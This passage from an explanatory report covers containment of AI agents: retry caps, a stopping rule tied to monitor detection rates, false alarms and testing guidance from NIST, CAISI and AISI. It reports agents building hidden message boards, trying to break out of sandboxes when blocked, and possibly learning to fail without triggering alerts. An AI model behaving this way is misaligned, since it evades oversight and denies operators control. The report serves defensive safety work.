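Deleting shared files, accounts and credentials between runs makes attempts independent again, so a cap based on independent tests still applies. It doesn't make the barrier any stronger. The deletion has to be thorough. On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to exchange messages and removed the 22 administrator accounts.

However, deleting files doesn't remove what a model has learned in training. After OpenAI erased the first message board, agents running the research model soon built another. Withdrawing the model, as OpenAI eventually did, is drastic, but it is hard to see a less drastic way to rule out memory carried over from training.

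#### Stopping at the first suspicious event

A stopping rule can limit the risk without any count of attempts. Suppose a monitor notices each failed attempt with probability d, and the operator then stops every run. Each attempt ends in a breach with probability p, in a detected failure with probability (1 − p)d, or in an undetected failure, after which the agent tries again. Even with unlimited retries, the chance that a breach comes before the first detection is

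p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p = 0.1% and d = 10%, this is just under 1%. A monitor that catches only one failure in ten therefore keeps the risk below 1% however many attempts the agent makes. Without a monitor, staying below 1% would require a cap of ten attempts. If d is zero, the formula gives 100%, because the agent can keep trying until it succeeds.

In practice, d can be very low. In AISI's cloud exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, though a more advanced system flagged some of the aggressive behaviour as abnormal. The formula also assumes that misses are random, but an agent that learns to fail without triggering alerts lowers d as it goes. If workers run in parallel, the total number of attempts also includes those they complete before the stop takes effect.

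Most importantly, the alarm has to lead to a stop, which the alert at OpenAI on 27 June did not do. OpenAI's new rule on monitoring models' reasoning covers training and evaluations, and for Astra-class models it also covers all other use with tools.

False alarms determine how disruptive this defence is. If one ordinary run in 1,000 triggers an alert, a fleet that makes 10,000 runs a day would stop about ten times daily. An outsider could also trigger alerts on purpose to halt a company's agents, just as an attacker can lock people out of their accounts by typing wrong passwords. NIST permits extra measures against such lockouts. A rule for agents might likewise limit the disruption by stopping one group of related runs before stopping the whole fleet.

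#### Testing again, and changing what agents want to do

Operators need to re-estimate p whenever the model changes. AISI plans to repeat its cloud exercise as models improve. OpenAI notes that the environment changes too, since several harmless-looking updates can combine to open a gap. It recommends having agents continuously attack a company's own defences. AISI also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set, so an operator who keeps an older model in service, for example as a fallback, should keep testing it too.

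In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, calls a sole focus on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will search for holes if their motives stay the same. Her argument is about q, the chance that an agent tries to break out. Reducing q a hundredfold allows a hundred times as many runs at the same risk, without any change to the sandbox. But q is the harder quantity to guarantee, since it rose sharply when agents met blocked tasks or saw others misbehave, so it makes sense to improve the sandbox as well.

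### What official guidance covers

Official advice on attempts and budgets is mostly about how to measure models. CAISI recommends testing a hijacking attack several times when an attacker could easily repeat it, and reporting results for each kind of harm as well as the average. An average alone may not show that one attack sends a harmless email while another steals a user's files.

In January 2026, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance on choosing, running and reporting automated tests of language models and agents. According to a public response, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2*, the draft covers agents' budgets of tokens, time and money, and when to stop open-ended tasks.

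An international evaluation network published its own best-practice document in July (NAAIMES, 2026). It does not cover adversarial testing of safeguards or the special problems of testing agents, such as how to configure a sandbox. For those it refers readers to the NIST draft and an example protocol from METR, among other sources.

AISI wants testers to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell a weak model from one that ran out of budget. It says some organisations do this, but the practice is inconsistent. AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and is developing ways to forecast results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones.

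Anthropic has published hijacking rates for different numbers of attempts, the kind of information needed to set a retry cap, but those rates come from particular attackers and test scenarios. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced no cap on retries or total spending. NIST's login standard is more concrete than what either company has published, because it sets a fixed maximum and states the reason for it.
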